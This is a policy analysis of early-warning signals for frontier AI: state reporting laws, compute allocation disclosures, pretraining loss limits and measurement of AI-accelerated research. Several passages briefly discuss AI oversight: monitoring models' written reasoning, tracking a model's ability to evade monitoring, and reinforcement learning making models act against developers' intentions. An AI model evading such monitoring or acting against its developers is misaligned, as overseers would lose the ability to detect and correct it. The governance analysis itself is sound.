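Outsiders know almost nothing about what the state learned in the first year. SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law, and the first annual overview of anonymised incidents is not due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not give the emergency office the right to inspect a model or a company's records.

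An outside review of a similar document suggests that officials should not rely on a company's summary alone. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found that the report's staff survey showed little about the level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR caught this because Anthropic had given it unpublished material, which California's officials cannot demand under SB 53.

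New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model, with some differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has produced no reports yet. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

Federal law does not appear to have displaced these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, and wrote that the federal government was grappling with the same questions. Congress could still override the state laws, which would end the only American duty to report on internal use that provides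 early warning.

### How companies divide their computing power

A developer can use its chips to serve customers, train models or run experiments. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their chips among these uses. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests categories such as AI research, safety research and serving outside users. Third-party auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland considers publishing the reports desirable but not essential, and he does not say how often companies should submit them.

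Anthropic had already taken a step in this direction in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research AI does, and how well it can oversee its AI agents. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can monitor these measures and report incidents. Until they start work, outsiders cannot verify the figures.

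Reports on compute allocation cover activity that a training-run notice misses. Reinforcement learning and thousands of small experiments all use research chips, even if no single run comes near a threshold. But the reports provide little information about any particular model. A company that always uses half its compute for research would report the same share whether it made little progress that year or a breakthrough.

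A sudden shift is more informative, if officials hear of it in time. Suppose a company moves 100,000 chips from customers to research on 1 January and starts a 90-day training run. With monthly reports, officials would see the change in early February, when the run was about a third complete. With quarterly reports, they would see it in April, after the run had finished. Either way, they would have to ask what the company was using the chips for.

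According to Lifland, auditors would need to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no other chips. The first check is difficult because categories of use overlap. For example, a company could do research with a model that it officially runs for customers, or buy the same help from a competitor's public model.

The second check has to account for nearly all of a company's chips. A company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days using a tenth of its chips at 40% of peak speed. An auditor who could account for only 90% of the chips might therefore miss an entire run of that size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, which auditors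 could compare with a company's own total. Such estimates would expose a large discrepancy, but they would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to reveal a missing 10%.

Lifland mainly wants to make it possible to slow AI development, and he argues that most ways of doing so depend on knowing how the chips are being used. If a government only delays large training runs, researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller ones, and the next large run benefits from all those improvements at once. He calls this a "software overhang". It also matters for early warning, because officials who had received no notices for six months might think that progress had paused even though a bigger jump than usual was coming.

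### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to a correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives them 60% has a loss of 0.51. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

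Training loss falls when a developer uses more compute, better data or better algorithms. A report on loss could therefore reveal an unusually good model trained below the compute thresholds. Kaplan notes that loss can also be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, so developers should use perplexity as a shared yardstick. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors judge OpenAI's progress, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

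The figures come from OpenAI's tests of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on this measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The full passage is in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

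OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to move from 0.70 to 0.68 at the older rate, but would take about seven weeks at the 2026 rate. Reviewing the limit yearly would have been enough in 2024, but a developer could now pass through the whole range between two quarterly meetings.

Training loss could give useful notice, because a developer measures it throughout pretraining and can predict the final value from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Officials could receive the forecast with a plan notice and the measured value when pretraining ends. For GPT-4, the measured value would have come about seven months before release. For Mythos Preview, going by the rough dates in the previous case study, it would have come 8 to 15 weeks before the partner release. But no government receives such reports, and OpenAI's proposal is for an industry standard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover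 (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that the proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether a developer has crossed a limit.

Training losses from different companies aren't directly comparable, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each 50%. It has predicted the word equally well, but its loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make them seem closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily prepare a shared set of test data.

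Kaplan raised three objections to a limit based on loss, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself and wanted other measurements alongside loss, so the objection applies mainly to a limit based on loss alone.

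Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this at once, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had honest reasons for choosing a new way of dividing text into tokens, or a training goal other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any abilities the developer has hidden.

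The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make a model act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share the concern about unused progress, and suspect that post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a limit on loss, because it would give some extra time and developers could improve the standard later.

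These objections are weaker against a requirement to report loss than against a limit on it. A company that only has to report its loss to officials has little reason to distort the number or change how it trains, unless a bad figure brings restrictions. For early warning, the first objection matters most. A sharp fall in loss is good evidence that a stronger model is coming, but an unchanged loss is not good evidence that no stronger model is coming. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

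### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI makes research faster, officials have less time to prepare than past trends suggest. If the pace doubles, models improve as much in the six months after a plan notice as they used to in a year.

The easiest measures to report are poor guides to this pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the second figure overstates productivity because it counts lines of code, not their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

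The speed-up an organisation reports from AI can vary greatly depending on whether it counts researchers' productivity or the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need chips for experiments, so making them four times as productive does not make models improve four times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple economic model to estimate that AI would have to speed up researchers' work four- to ninefold to double the overall pace. She estimates that the figure would be nearer ten after several months of faster progress, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show why a government form would have to define "speed-up", since one company could otherwise write 2 and another 10 to describe the same situation.

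METR has made the most thorough outside attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, so a government that tracked only the size of training runs would have missed it.

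This finding depended on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that Mythos had brought a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. The internal models made that claim untenable. Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's results with METR. Such forecasts would be especially useful to officials because they would come as early as a training notice and also give some information about what the model may be able to do.

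According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic explained that the redactions were meant to keep out information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning. The missing parts include its analysis of what might slow progress down.

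Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much this control can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was accurate for the central estimate, but readers would probably have assumed the figure was well below 2.

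Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses the factor of 2 to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, neither Anthropic nor METR can tell 1.97 from 2. A government would do better to ask for the estimate and its range every quarter than to wait for a company to declare that it has crossed a threshold.

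In October Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the framework would give federal officials a closer look at this work while Jay Clayton's task force decides how the government should deal with developers. A legal duty would cover companies that have not invited anyone to study them. Officials would still need something like METR's access to check the disclosures, and a study that takes 11 weeks per company would be hard to repeat every quarter.

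### Gains that a training-run notice misses

The table compares these signals with a US plan notice in three situations that a government would want to know about. It assumes that companies report honestly and that auditors can check the figures.

| Signal | Strong model trained below 10^26 FLOP | Gain from reinforcement learning on an existing model | Model above 10^26 FLOP that stays internal |
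|---|---|---|---|
| Plan notice at 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Missed, unless the added training counts and passes the threshold | Caught before training, if the company plans ahead |
| SB 53 summary | Missed | Possible, if the model is above 10^26 FLOP | Caught within about three months of the risk assessment |
| Compute allocation | Visible only as research activity | Visible only as research activity | Visible only as research activity |
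| Pretraining loss | Caught when pretraining ends, or earlier by forecast | Missed | Caught when pretraining ends, or earlier by forecast |
| Report on AI-led research | Visible as a faster pace, if it covers internal models | Visible as a faster pace, if it covers internal models | Visible as a faster pace, if it covers internal models |

The best supplement to advance notice of a training run is training loss for efficient new models and internal test scores for reinforcement learning. Reports on compute allocation and research are more useful for estimating how fast the whole field is moving than for predicting a particular release. A government that received all this information could still be surprised by a small developer, because current proposals focus on the largest companies.

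Notice of a planned training run is also easier for outsiders to check. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs a large cluster for weeks, and satellite images can at least show whether a company has one. Loss figures, internal test scores and staff surveys exist only in a company's own records. Apart from California's summaries, nearly all reporting of this information is voluntary, so a company can stop when the numbers become embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

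Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from other developers, a concern that confidential reports to the government would address. BIS could collect these reports through another survey like the one in 2024, with questions on forecast loss, the share of chips used for research, and the scores of models in internal use. Mowshowitz wants Congress to get the evidence on research speed more quickly by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full METR report.
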